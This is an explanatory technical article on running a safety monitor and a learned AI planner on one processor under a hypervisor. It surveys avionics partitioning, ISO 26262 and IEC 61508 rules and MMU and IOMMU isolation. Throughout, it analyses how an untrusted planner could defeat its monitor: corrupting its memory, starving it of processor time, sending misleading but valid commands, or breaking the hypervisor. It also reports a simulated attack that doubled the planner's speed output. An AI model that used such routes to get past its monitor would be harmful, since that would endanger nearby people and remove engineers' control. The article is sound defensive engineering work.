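# Running a safety monitor and AI software on one processor: hypervisor partitioning and freedom from interference

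## Why safety monitors and AI software share a processor

A safety monitor is software that checks a machine's state or its commands. It limits, replaces or stops any command that is unsafe. Where a neural network plans the movements of a robot or vehicle, the monitor sits between the network and the motors. Builders increasingly run the two on a single processor, each in its own partition, which is a set of software with a fixed share of memory, processor time and devices. A hypervisor or a separation kernel, both fairly thin layers of software, keeps the partitions apart. This separation is meant to provide freedom from interference, which means that a failure in one partition cannot cause a failure in the other that violates a safety requirement. The technique grew out of military computer security in the early 1980s and aircraft electronics in the 1990s.

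### What the monitor does

A learned planner takes in camera images, distance readings and sometimes a written instruction, and outputs movement commands. It is trained on examples, and its behaviour on inputs unlike those examples is hard to predict. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) is a benchmark of seven vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn images and an instruction into robot movements. In undisturbed tests, CogACT succeeded in 94% of attempts and AVA-VLA in 95%. Under disturbances such as distracting objects and dropped actions, CogACT fell to 58% and AVA-VLA to 50%. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that success dropped from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to conditions such as the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position. Both benchmarks show that a high score under clean conditions is a poor guide to performance under other conditions.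 They measure success at manipulation tasks rather than collisions, so neither gives an accident rate for a machine that drives around.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) treats AI components as untrustworthy by definition, and much of its argument concerns the software that runs the neural networks. They typically run on Linux with frameworks such as PyTorch, which are large bodies of code that draw on many third-party libraries and whose developers did not follow safety-industry practice. Any of this code may contain vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. The frameworks, and the graphics processors that speed them up, are also designed for a good average response time, so answers occasionally arrive very late. Developers of robot models do not claim that their models can be trusted with safety either. Google DeepMind's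 *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that stop work when a person enters their operating area, but cautions that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that some component must have the authority to intervene, so a monitor that only raised an alarm would be of little use. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) sorts designs by how they handle a bad command. A shield rejects the command or substitutes another. A safety filter changes the command only as much as needed to satisfy a safety condition. Runtime assurance hands control to a trusted backup once the machine leaves a defined operating envelope. In its classic form, the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches between a high-performance controller with no guarantee and a simple controller that engineers can analyse. The term "safety monitor" covers all three.

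*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains the appeal to companies in terms of the safety case, the documented argument that a machine is acceptably safe. If that argument rests on the checking component alone, a company can retrain or replace its planner without making the argument again. This works only if the checking component keeps working while the planner misbehaves, which is fairly easy to believe when the two run on separate computers.

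### One chip instead of two

Yen, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Jiao* why robot builders are moving away from the usual arrangement of microcontrollers for the motors and a separate Linux machine for perception. Every added sensor or accelerator brings more wiring, expense and points of failure, while limits on cost, weight and power push teams toward fewer chips. Nesti and colleagues give much the same reasons. Chip makers now sell the shared arrangement ready-made. NVIDIA, for example, offers robot builders a hypervisor with one virtual machine for AI workloads under Linux and another for safety-critical functions.

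Shared memory also allows quick exchange of data. In the rover that Nesti and colleagues built, a 64-byte message took at most 10 microseconds to travel from the safety partition to the AI partition and back in more than 99% of 10,000 runs. This speed matters more on machines with short control cycles. The rover's cycle was 100 milliseconds, so an ordinary cable between two boards would surely have been fast enough. The team also tested an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor must keep upright, with a cycle of 4 milliseconds. Its full control loop, including the neural network's computation, took up to 3.98 milliseconds, which left no time for a slow link.

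Sharing a processor still took a lot of work. Every sensor needed a port that belonged to the right partition, and the rover's safety software used two cores, one more than the pendulum's.

### Kernels, virtual machines and safety grades

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. A processor has at least two modes, and ordinary programs run in a restricted one. In that mode, a circuit in the processor called the memory management unit (MMU) checks or translates every address a program uses, based on tables that only the kernel can change. If the tables give two programs separate regions of memory, neither can overwrite the other, however faulty it is. The kernel also divides processor time between programs. It lets one program run for a while, saves the contents of the processor's registers, loads those of the next program and lets that one continue.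 Each program resumes exactly where it stopped and can detect the interruption only from the time that has passed.

Linux already protects programs from one another like this, but the protection depends on a great deal of code. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) notes this drawback of standard operating systems in general. The alternative is a small layer at the bottom that does little except keep partitions apart, with separate operating-system services inside each partition.

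A hypervisor is software that provides virtual machines, each of which gives a complete operating system what appears to be its own computer. A type-1 hypervisor runs directly on the hardware, while a type-2 hypervisor, the kind people use to run Windows on a Mac, runs on top of another operating system and depends on it. Hypervisors usually keep virtual machines out of each other's memory with a second set of address tables underneath the operating system's own. Linux still manages its own tables, but the hypervisor's tables determine which physical memory Linux's addresses reach, so even a Linux kernel that is malfunctioning badly should stay inside its region. In robots and vehicles, the hypervisor often assigns cores and memory to each partition at start-up and doesn't change the allocation while the machine runs.

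The safety partition usually contains a real-time operating system, which is designed for predictability more than speed. Engineers can work out the latest time each task will finish. On the pendulum, such a system ran the safety monitor every 2 milliseconds and the motor control every 4, and each run had to finish before the next began.

Safety standards grade a system by how much depends on it. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, has automotive levels from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, plus the label QM (quality management) for software with no safety grade. A higher grade requires more rigorous design, testing and documentation. A planner that its developers keep retraining, and that runs on Linux with many third-party libraries, ordinarily has no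 safety grade.

### From separate avionics computers to the Gold Standard

Aircraft builders had to handle functions of different safety grades long before roboticists did. For decades, the autopilot, autothrottle, flight-management system and other functions each had their own computer, which engineers call a federated arrangement. Because the computers shared almost nothing, a fault in one could not easily spread to another. But this required a lot of hardware. According to Rushby, the major functions of a large airliner used up to 50 processors. Separation also had a safety drawback, because engine thrust and pitch angle affect each other. With the autothrottle managing thrust and the autopilot managing pitch, each kept disrupting the other's work.

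The idea of rebuilding such separation inside one machine came from military security. When Rushby wrote *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981), computers that handled secrets relied on a kernel that enforced one system-wide security policy, and on a growing list of privileged programs exempt from it. Rushby proposed that designers first imagine each component on its own machine, with a few known wires between the machines. They would then write a kernel, called a separation kernel, that recreates this arrangement on one processor so faithfully that the components cannot tell the difference. A separation kernel resembles a hypervisor, except that its virtual machines need not be copies of the underlying hardware, and it must provide communication channels between some partitions while allowing no others.

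Rushby's working example was a kernel from the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in England, for the PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It occupied about 5,000 words and gave each program a fixed region of memory. The designers banned direct memory access because a device that reads and writes memory by itself bypasses the MMU. The kernel did no scheduling, so each program ran until its own code released the processor. Rushby thought this acceptable because a program that hogged the machine would harm reliability but not expose secrets. On that kernel, a planner could not tamper with a speed limiter, but it could keep the limiter from ever running by not releasing the processor.

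Integrated modular avionics puts several flight functions on a common computer, so it must prevent a fault in one function from affecting the others. The Boeing 777 entered service with such a system in 1995. Rushby's 1999 report, funded by NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration among others, set out requirements for partitioning on aircraft, using the older federated design, in which each function has its own computer, as the benchmark. Under its "Gold Standard", a partitioned system should contain faults as well as an ideal system in which every partition has its own processor and peripherals, and every message between partitions has its own dedicated line.

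This standard is useful for reasoning, but nobody can test software on an imaginary computer. Engineers at the avionics firm Collins therefore suggested another form, which Rushby adopted as the "Alternative Gold Standard". It requires a partition's software to behave and perform the same way whatever runs in the other partitions. A team can then test its software with the other partitions empty, or filled with simple stand-ins, and rely on the results once the real software is installed. Rushby conceded that the rule has a weakness, because partitions are seldom isolated. Some exist to send data to others, so the rule needs an exception for effects that the designers intend. A monitor that takes the planner's commands as input falls under that exception.

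Rushby split the hazards of sharing into two kinds, and later work on partitioning still uses this division. Spatial partitioning means that software in one partition cannot alter another's code or its private data, whether in memory or in transit, and cannot command its private devices or actuators. Temporal partitioning means that software in one partition cannot affect the service another gets from a shared resource. That service includes the resource's speed and how often, how promptly, how regularly and for how long the other partition can use it. Researchers now usually call these spatial and temporal isolation.

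Aviation cared about partitioning largely for economic reasons, which also apply to AI software. Without partitioning, a fault in a minor program could make a critical one fail, so developers would have to assure every program on the computer to the grade of the most critical. Rushby cites the loss of the Phobos 1 spacecraft as an example of such a fault, attributing it to a keyboard buffer that overflowed into the memory of a flight-control function. Assuring a neural network and Linux to the top grade is hardly feasible, so the monitor needs its own computer unless the partitioning works.

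### A robot with a speed limiter

A mobile robot that works among people might run an AI partition and a safety partition on one main chip, under a type-1 hypervisor. The AI partition runs Linux and a learned planner, and has the camera and the network connection. The safety partition runs a real-time operating system and a speed limiter, has the LiDAR (a laser distance sensor), and is the only partition that can command the motors. In each cycle, the limiter reads the LiDAR and writes the distances to a region of shared memory that the planner can read but not write. The planner writes its proposed speed and turning rate to another region. The limiter reads the proposal, lowers the speed if an obstacle is near, and sends the result to the motors. If no fresh proposal arrives, the limiter stops the robot.

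The rover that Nesti and colleagues tested closely resembles this example, except that its safety partition ran a stripped-down Ubuntu Linux instead of a real-time system. Its limiter used three zones around the vehicle. It capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the next. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a human operator acknowledged the stop. When the team threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, the limiter triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. The team also simulated a network attack that doubled the planner's output, to as much as 2 metres per second. The limiter slowed the rover near walls, and the rover finished its course.

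The simulated attack changed only one number inside the AI partition, and the team acknowledges that it may not count as a proper cyber-attack. The test did not include attempts to write to the limiter's memory, deprive it of processor time or break the hypervisor. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the team kept the rover's side zones small to avoid needless stops. They justified this by assuming that the network's output could never exceed 1 metre per second, but the attack removed that limit. The rover came through the test safely, but the size of its side zones had depended on a property of the network they were meant to check.

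A monitor can have final control over a machine without handling every command. In the design of Yen and colleagues, a separate controller drives the motors, but the monitor's partition controls the electrical lines for motor power, brakes and emergency stop, so it can halt the machine whatever commands are on their way to the motors.

Suppliers and researchers make strong statements about such systems. QNX's *Simplifying Safety in Robotics* describes a hypervisor that "enforces strict partitioning" between the certified safety software and the AI partition, and Nesti and colleagues write that their safety partition "cannot be interfered with". For the example robot, the claim is that the speed limiter works whatever happens in the planner's partition. It has five premises, and all of them must hold:

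1. The AI partition cannot write to the limiter's memory or operate its devices, here the LiDAR and the motor controller. This has to cover devices that access memory directly as well as programs.
2. The AI partition cannot take the limiter's time. At 3 metres per second, roughly the rover's top speed, a robot covers 30 centimetres in one 100-millisecond cycle, so a limiter that misses a few cycles may brake too late with all its code and data intact.
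3. The AI partition cannot mislead the limiter through messages it is allowed to send. Separate computers would be no better here, because the same message could travel over a cable.
4. The AI partition cannot break the partitioning layer, which is itself software and may have faults of its own.
5. The limiter and the planner do not fail together through the hardware they share, such as a power supply, a clock or a memory chip. Rushby left processor failure outside the purpose of partitioning, on the ground that each function would be just as exposed on a processor of its own. That is true of each function taken singly, but on a shared chip one power fault can take away the planner and its monitor at the same moment.

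## What the safety standards require: freedom from interference and independence

A fault in the planner can spread to the speed limiter on the same processor, or a single power fault can stop both. In functional-safety standards, freedom from interference means that faults in one component can't spread to another. Independence requires this too, and also that no shared cause can make both components fail. ISO 26262 has the most precise definitions of these terms. It applies only to road vehicles in series production, but engineers who build other machines often borrow its definitions.

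### Two definitions

*Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018) defines freedom from interference as the "absence of cascading failures" between elements where such a failure could violate a safety requirement. An element can be anything from a whole subsystem to a chip or a piece of software. In a cascading failure, one element fails, from a cause inside or outside it, and then makes another fail. In a common-cause failure, a single event or root cause directly makes two or more elements fail. *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary from the toolmaker Ansys, defines independence as the absence of dependent failures that could violate a safety requirement. Dependent failures include both cascading and common-cause failures.

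In the example robot, a cascading failure could start with a bug in the planner's camera driver that sends an image to the wrong address, where it overwrites the LiDAR distances that the limiter has just stored. The limiter then calculates a safe speed from pixels, and the robot drives into someone. A common-cause failure could start with the supply voltage dipping for a few microseconds. The dip corrupts a number in the planner, which then commands full speed, and also freezes the core that runs the limiter. Neither failure causes the other. A hypervisor that isolated the partitions perfectly would prevent the camera driver accident, but not the one caused by the voltage dip.

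The 2011 edition of the standard kept cascading failures and common-cause failures strictly separate. Since 2018, the standard has allowed for a cascading failure to be the root cause of a common-cause failure. This can happen with a hypervisor, because if the planner crashes it, every partition goes down at once.

Both definitions cover only failures that could violate a safety requirement. If the planner crashes and its proposals stop arriving, the limiter stops the robot, so the design need not prevent the crash. exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* adds that the definition of freedom from interference does not depend on ASILs, so it also applies between two elements with the same ASIL.

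The definition's wording also has a gap. In the mailing-list post *A question about ISO26262*, Haworth (2017) pointed out that a cascading failure has to start with a failure, yet one element can make another fail while performing its own function correctly. For example, a planner could produce every plan correctly and on time, but read so many images from memory that the limiter's reads become too slow. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover this case. Drew (2017) replied that anyone who used the wording as an excuse to leave such a component unfixed had bigger problems than the wording. This is surely good engineering advice, but the 2018 definition still requires an initial failure, and heavy memory traffic is normal operation for a neural network.

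### Three groups of interference

Part 6 of ISO 26262, on software, has an annex that lists examples of faults through which one software element can disturb another. AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises vehicle software, reproduces these lists in its guide. The faults fall into three groups.

- **Timing and execution.** This group contains blocked execution, deadlocks (tasks wait for each other forever), livelocks (tasks keep reacting to each other and get nothing done), wrongly allocated processor time and faulty synchronisation.
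- **Memory.** Here the annex lists corrupted content, reading or writing memory that belongs to another element, inconsistent data, and stack overflow or underflow. Data can become inconsistent if, for example, the limiter reads the planner's proposal halfway through an update and gets the new speed with the old turning rate.
- **Exchange of information.** Messages can arrive twice, late, in the wrong order, corrupted or not at all. An extra message can slip in, or a message can come from the wrong sender or go to the wrong receiver. Several receivers can get different versions, or only some of them get anything. Finally, an element can block the channel.

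AUTOSAR treats protection against reading another element's ordinary memory as optional. Reading a device register, however, can cause interference, because it can acknowledge an interrupt and so clear the signal that new data has arrived. If the planner could read the LiDAR's registers, it might make the limiter miss a measurement just by reading them.

The faults in the exchange group all concern message delivery, and AUTOSAR's message protection addresses them. The sender adds a checksum, a counter and an identifier, and the receiver checks them and detects when a message doesn't arrive in time. A proposal to drive at 2 metres per second toward a wall passes all these checks if it arrives once, intact and on time. A team can therefore deal with all three groups of faults and still have a limiter that makes wrong decisions because the planner's correctly delivered messages contain wrong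 information.

The lists are only examples, and other authors have longer ones. In *Protecting Software Components from Interference in an ISO 26262 System*, a paper from the operating-system maker QNX, Hobbs and Zheng include the exhaustion of shared resources. A process that keeps opening files without closing them can use up the system's file descriptors, the numbered handles for open files, so that a critical process cannot open the file it needs. The planner and the limiter have separate operating systems, so they don't share file descriptors, but they do share the layer underneath. Blasum, who works for SYSGO, which makes a partitioning kernel, notes in *Partitioning in Safety and Security* that such a kernel needs storage of its own for each thread it manages, and must give each partition a quota so that none can use up the supply.

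The difficulty of achieving freedom from interference depends on the platform. *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* (2025) describes robust protection in Classic AUTOSAR, which carmakers use on small controllers, but significant challenges in Adaptive AUTOSAR, which is meant for the more powerful computers that automated driving needs.

### Coexistence and decomposition

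Part 9 of ISO 26262 contains the rules that determine which of the two properties a design needs.

ISO 26262's criteria for coexistence apply when software of different grades shares a computer. According to AUTOSAR, a team must either develop all the software to the highest ASIL present or ensure that components with a lower ASIL cannot interfere with those that have a higher one. Freedom from interference is enough for coexistence. The rule covers only one direction, because the 2011 edition of Part 9, as quoted by Hobbs and Zheng, defines interference as a cascading failure from an element with a lower ASIL, or none, to one with a higher ASIL. A limiter that slowed the planner down would not break this rule, though Hobbs and Zheng warn that interference in any direction can violate a safety requirement.

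If the team relies on partitioning, Part 6 requires the partitioning software to meet the highest ASIL of anything in its partitions, so an ASIL D limiter needs an ASIL D hypervisor. At ASIL D, the partitioning also needs support from dedicated hardware, such as a memory management unit, or something equivalent.

ASIL decomposition lets a team meet a high-grade safety requirement with elements developed to lower grades. The team gives redundant safety requirements to two elements, each of which can meet the safety goal without the other. For instance, a carmaker might meet an ASIL D requirement with two speed limiters, each developed to ASIL B and each able to slow the car by itself. This works only if the two limiters seldom fail together. Because a common-cause failure could disable both, decomposition requires "sufficient independence", and freedom from interference is not enough. Decomposition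 does not loosen the targets for random hardware failures, and the reviews, audits and assessments that confirm functional safety stay at the grade of the safety goal.

To justify either property, the team carries out a dependent failure analysis. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, this analysis aims to find any single event or cause that could defeat the independence or freedom from interference that the design needs.

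### A monitor above an ungraded planner

The example robot's design could fall under either rule, depending on how its builders assign the safety requirement. Suppose they follow ISO 26262 and the speed limit near people is rated ASIL D. They can assign the whole requirement to the limiter and none of it to the planner. The planner is then ordinary QM software that shares the chip, and the rule on coexistence requires only freedom from interference. But under Part 9, they can also decompose the requirement into an ASIL D part for the limiter and a QM part for the planner. If they do this, the limiter and planner must be independent, even though the robot is the same.

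What should settle the matter is whether the safety argument relies on the planner being safe most of the time.

If the engineers assume that the planner may demand full speed toward a person at any moment, any failure of the limiter is dangerous whenever it happens. A voltage dip that disables both the planner and the limiter is then no worse than one that disables the limiter alone, and the engineers already counted both when they calculated how often the limiter fails. They need a very reliable limiter, and they need to know that the planner cannot disable it, but independence between the two would add nothing.

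Suppose the engineers accept a less reliable limiter, reasoning that its failure matters only if the planner issues a dangerous command at the same time. They are multiplying two small probabilities, and the product is correct only if the two failures coincide no more often than they would by chance. This condition is called independence. Ansys' glossary defines independent failures as those whose joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities.

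Engineers can make the second argument, which relies on independence, without noticing. In ISO 26262, a dual-point failure requires two independent faults. Ansys' standard example is a fault in a function combined with a fault in the mechanism that protects against it. A team that classifies "planner misbehaves and limiter fails" as a dual-point failure has therefore assumed independence, regardless of what it has written about coexistence. The rover's builders relied on their network in a similar way when they sized the rover's side zones.

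Part 1 of IEC 61508 covers control systems that their builders do not designate as safety-related, but whose failures a safety system has to catch. The builders must support the dangerous failure rate they claim for the control system with data, and they may not claim a rate below one failure per 100,000 hours. The control system must also be independent of the safety system. The data requirement is awkward to meet with a learned planner, because each retraining puts the claimed failure rate, and therefore the safety argument, in doubt.

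### What a small dependence costs

Some invented numbers show how much can hang on this. Suppose the planner commands unsafe motion once per 1,000 hours, and the limiter fails on 1 demand in 10,000. If the failures are independent, harm gets through at a rate of

10⁻³ per hour × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour,

or once in 10 million hours.

Now suppose that 1 unsafe episode in 1,000 also disables the limiter. Those episodes cause harm at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour. In the other 999, the limiter still fails at its ordinary rate, which adds just under 10⁻⁷. The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, eleven times the original figure. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year would have more than four such events a year instead of one every two and a half years. The limiter still works in 99.89% of unsafe episodes, so a test campaign that included a few hundred would probably not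 reveal the problem.

In general, if the planner commands unsafe motion at rate *r*, the limiter fails on a fraction *p* of ordinary demands, and a fraction *d* of unsafe episodes disables it, harm gets through at a rate of *r* × (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *p*). When *d* is much larger than *p*, the quality of the limiter hardly matters:

| Share of unsafe episodes that disable the limiter | Harm per hour, limiter fails on 1 demand in 10,000 | Harm per hour, limiter fails on 1 demand in 100,000 |
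|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the bottom row, a limiter ten times as good reduces the harm by only 8%. The tolerable failure rate in IEC 61508 falls by a factor of ten with each SIL, so a team could pay to raise the limiter by a whole level and reduce the harm very little.

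The sum is the same whatever disables the limiter. The planner may have starved it of processor time, which is a cascading failure, or an overheating chip may have disrupted both the planner and the limiter. Freedom from interference removes only the contribution from cascading failures.

Measuring *d* directly is impractical. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000, a team would have to observe about 300,000 unsafe episodes without the limiter being disabled in any of them. At one episode per 1,000 hours, this would take 300 million hours of driving. Engineers can provoke unsafe episodes to speed this up, but they will only provoke the kinds they have thought of, so the argument that *d* is small has to rest mostly on the design.

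### IEC 61508 on a single computer

The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, a British industry body's guide for assessors, sets out how IEC 61508 treats software with mixed functions. If software implements both safety functions and other functions, all of it counts as safety-related. If it implements safety functions with different SILs, all of it takes the highest SIL. Both rules have an exception for designs that demonstrate adequate independence between the functions. Without this exception, the planner, PyTorch and Linux would all need to meet the limiter's SIL, which would be impractical.

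To use the exception, a team must show that the functions are independent in both space and time, or that it controls any violation of that independence, and must document the justification. The second option is useful in practice. For example, if a timer that the AI partition cannot interfere with cuts motor power whenever the limiter misses a cycle, the planner may occasionally delay the limiter without making the robot dangerous.

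"Independence" has a narrower meaning in this IEC 61508 rule than in ISO 26262. The rule concerns how software elements on one computer affect each other, so it is much closer to freedom from interference. IEC 61508 covers common-cause hardware failures in other provisions. An engineer who interprets "independent" on an IEC 61508 certificate in the ISO 26262 sense will overestimate what the certificate covers.

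Annex F of Part 3 describes how to achieve such separation. Its spatial condition is that one element must not change the data another element uses, and in particular that a non-safety element must not do so. That is less than the spatial isolation that Rushby described for aircraft, which also covers private devices. It does not forbid reading. The temporal condition is that one element must not make another malfunction by taking too much processor time or by locking a resource they share. The suggested techniques include:

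- memory protection in hardware, or separate processes with their own virtual memory;
- where the hardware offers no protection, analysis of the source code, and possibly the compiled code, to show that no element can overwrite another's data;
- fixed cyclic schedules, strict priorities, and time limits that end a task when it overruns.

The annex also advises against passing data from a lower-integrity element to a higher-integrity one unless the receiver can verify it. The limiter receives such data in every cycle, so it must check each proposal properly to follow this advice.

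IEC (2010) labels Annex F informative, which means it is advice and not binding. All software must still take the highest SIL unless the team shows independence, but the team may do so by methods other than those in Annex F. The assessors' guide is broader than Annex F about what to separate, and lists memory, processor time, input and output, and the operating system's pre-allocated data structures.

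The independence rule does not require separate hardware, and the title of Annex F refers to "software elements on a single computer". The assessors' guide also lists monitoring by diverse techniques, with monitor and monitored function "in the same computer", among techniques of particular value at SIL 3 and SIL 4. The guide covers SIL 4 only in part, though, so it is weak evidence for that level. Part 2 does create a need for more hardware in some cases, because it limits the SIL that a complex chip can reach without redundancy. By the usual route, which depends on how many of the chip's failures are safe or detected, a single channel can reach SIL 3 at best, and only with very thorough self-tests.

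Some process plants combine their ordinary control system with the safety system that shuts the plant down, which offers a precedent for combining safety and non-safety functions. The 61508 Association (2023) recommends that engineers still treat the two systems as separate, with separate documentation and test procedures, and preferably separate design teams. A robot company could adopt all of these practices, whatever chip it uses.

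*Development and Certification of Dependable Mixed-Criticality Embedded Systems* (Larrucea Ortube, 2017) concludes that the measures in IEC 61508 are mostly designed for single-core chips, where two programs never use a resource at the same instant. The dissertation presents safety arguments for a hypervisor, its partitions and a multicore chip, and a certification body assessed these arguments. On a multicore chip, two cores can access the same memory simultaneously, which makes independence in time much more expensive to assess. The chips that run robot planners all have several cores, so this criticism applies to nearly every design covered here.

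The other criticism concerns the analysis. Ladkin (2013), in *Separating critical software modules from non-critical software modules*, observed that IEC 61508 requires an analysis to establish non-interference, and asked how anyone shows that the analysis "is done well". No standard can fully answer this, because two competent teams could analyse the same hypervisor and find different ways one partition can disturb another.

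### Robots and aircraft

Robot builders mostly work with ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of machine controls. It grades safety functions by performance level, from PL a to PL e (the strictest), and sorts hardware structures into categories. Its rules for application software allow safety and non-safety code in one component if the two are in separate blocks with well-defined data links. They forbid combining signals in a way that lets non-safety data weaken a safety signal. For example, a program may not release a brake when either the limiter or the planner approves.

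Of the standards compared here, ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, comes closest to demanding separate hardware, because of hardware faults rather than AI software. Unless a risk assessment justified something else, the 2011 edition required PL d with a category 3 structure for a robot's safety functions, or SIL 2 with hardware that tolerates one fault. In category 3, no single fault may cause the loss of the safety function. A limiter that depends on one core, one clock and one power supply cannot meet this requirement alone, however good the hypervisor is. The builder needs a second channel, such as a small safety controller that can stop the motors, or a chip with enough internal redundancy to count as two channels. The 2025 edition specifies requirements for individual safety functions in more detail.

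Aviation has the longest experience with partitioning, and its rules are the most specific. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, states that a partitioned component must not "contaminate another component's code, I/O or data storage areas" (as quoted by Blasum), which protects devices as well as memory. A component may use the processor only during its scheduled time, and the partitioning software must have a software level at least as high as that of the most critical component it separates.

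ARINC 653, the specification for partitioned operating systems on aircraft, requires the system to block memory access outside a partition's own area, "at a minimum, write access". Blasum points out that this permits one partition to eavesdrop on another. Blocking reads as well matters when someone might attack the system, and it adds little overhead because the hardware already checks every access.

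DO-178C addresses the example robot more directly than ISO 26262 does, because it has a passage on safety monitors. Developers may lower the software level of a function if a monitor protects against its dangerous failures. The monitor must then take the level of the most severe failure it guards against, and the failure that causes the hazard must not also disable the monitor. In the worked example, the 1 unsafe episode in 1,000 that disables the limiter violates the second condition, whether the failure spread from the planner or came from a shared power supply.

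The European Union Aviation Safety Agency added AMC 20-193 for multicore processors in 2022. Applicants must identify their chip's interference channels, through which software on one core can affect software on another, and verify that their countermeasures work. These channels typically include shared caches and memory controllers. Applicants who demonstrate robust partitioning of both resources and time may verify each application separately; otherwise, they must test the software with all applications running together. Robust partitioning is close to Rushby's Alternative Gold Standard, under which a partition must behave the same whatever runs in the others. AMC 20-193 fills much of the gap that Larrucea Ortube found in IEC 61508.

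### New editions

ISO 26262 is under revision. ISO has listed the 2018 edition of Part 9 as "to be revised" since July 2024. It registered the new version as a project on 21 October 2024, and the project has since reached the working draft stage. Drafts for the committee and for national standards bodies are still to follow, so the rules on coexistence and decomposition may change. Until a new edition replaces it, teams have to meet the 2018 edition.

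IEC has been preparing a third edition of IEC 61508 for several years. Certificates and assessments apply to a named edition, and the assessors' guide, last corrected in October 2024, uses the 2010 edition. A hypervisor certified to that edition doesn't automatically meet a later one.

ISO and IEC have also been developing TS 22440, a technical specification on functional safety and AI systems. It follows their technical report TR 5469 (2024), which classifies uses of AI by their relation to the safety function. One class covers AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by increasing how often it has to act. Another covers AI that has no effect on the safety function because its behaviour is sufficiently segregated and controlled. The example robot's planner belongs in the first class even if the hypervisor is flawless, because the limiter has to act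 on each unsafe proposal.

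## Spatial isolation: memory, devices and direct memory access

For the example robot, the first premise is that the AI partition cannot change the speed limiter's memory or operate the LiDAR or motor controller. The hypervisor's address tables provide most of this protection against faulty programs. But cameras, network controllers and graphics processors (GPUs) write to memory on their own, and a few registers control the clocks, resets and interrupts of the whole chip. The builders must block each of these routes separately.

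### One write, two tables

Suppose the chip has 2,048 MB of memory, and the registers of its devices have higher addresses. Software operates a device by reading and writing its registers as if they were memory, so the same tables can protect both. The builders divide up the addresses as follows:

| Physical addresses | Contents | AI partition | Safety partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–16 MB | Hypervisor and its tables | No access | No access |
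| 16–80 MB | Limiter and its operating system | No access | Read and write |
| 80–81 MB | LiDAR distances | Read | Read and write |
| 81–82 MB | Planner's proposals | Read and write | Read |
| 128–2,048 MB | Linux and the planner | Read and write | No access |
| 3,000–3,001 MB | Registers of the camera, network controller and GPU | Read and write | No access |
| 3,001–3,002 MB | Registers of the LiDAR port and motor controller | No access | Read and write |
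| 3,002–3,003 MB | Interrupt, clock and reset registers | Only through the hypervisor | Only through the hypervisor |

Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2019), a guide to the company's 64-bit processors, describes how two tables enforce such a division. When the planner stores a number, the memory management unit (MMU) looks up the planner's address in a table that Linux controls. This lookup would give the physical address if there were no hypervisor, but here it gives an intermediate address, which the MMU looks up in a second table that only the hypervisor can change. On the robot, the second table adds 128 MB to every address in Linux's memory. If Linux's table gives 40 MB, the hypervisor's table gives 168 MB, and the processor stores the number at that address.

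Some of the limiter's data is at physical address 40 MB. Linux cannot reach it, however badly its own table is damaged, because the hypervisor's table maps Linux's intermediate address 40 MB to physical address 168 MB, and maps none of its intermediate addresses to physical memory between 16 and 80 MB. If Linux writes to an intermediate address that has no entry in the hypervisor's table, the processor abandons the write before it reaches memory, records the address and switches to the hypervisor. The hypervisor's response depends on the product. Jailhouse, an open-source hypervisor from Siemens, treats this as a violation and stops the offending partition, as its developers explain in *Look Mum, no VM Exits! (Almost)* (Ramsauer, Kiszka and colleagues, 2017).

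The planner may read the LiDAR distances but not write them. A faulty Linux kernel could mark their page as writable in its own table, but the MMU applies the stricter of the permissions in that table and the hypervisor's, so the write would still fail. Linux also cannot edit the hypervisor's table, which is in the first 16 MB of memory, a region that no partition's table covers. Only software running in the processor's hypervisor mode or above can change the register that holds the table's location.

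The tables map memory in pages, usually of 4 KB. If the registers of the LiDAR port and the camera shared a page, the hypervisor could only give a partition access to both devices or neither. For such cases, Rushby suggested a device-management partition, a small trusted program that controls both devices and passes on only permitted requests. That program needs as much scrutiny as the limiter.

### Devices that write to memory by themselves

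The Linux driver gives the camera's controller a starting address, and the controller writes each image straight to memory. This is direct memory access (DMA), and it saves the processor a lot of time it would otherwise spend copying images. The MMU checks only accesses by the processor's own cores, so it does not restrict these writes.

With the robot's address map, even a faultless Linux would corrupt the limiter's data. Linux reserves a buffer at 40 MB, which it treats as a physical address, and gives this address to the camera's controller. No table adds 128 MB to it, so the controller writes the image to the real 40 MB and overwrites the limiter's data. A faulty driver could also send the image anywhere else in memory.

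In 1999, Rushby proposed solving this by cutting or hard-wiring some of a device's address lines, so that it can only produce addresses inside its own partition, or by putting the device on a private bus with a small memory that bridges to the main one. Today's chips use an IOMMU, which Arm calls an SMMU. Each device's requests carry an identification number, which the SMMU uses to select an address table controlled by the hypervisor. If the camera's table matches the second-stage table for Linux, the image goes to 168 MB, and a request for an address without an entry fails. The network controller and the GPU need the same treatment, because both can write to memory without the processor's help.

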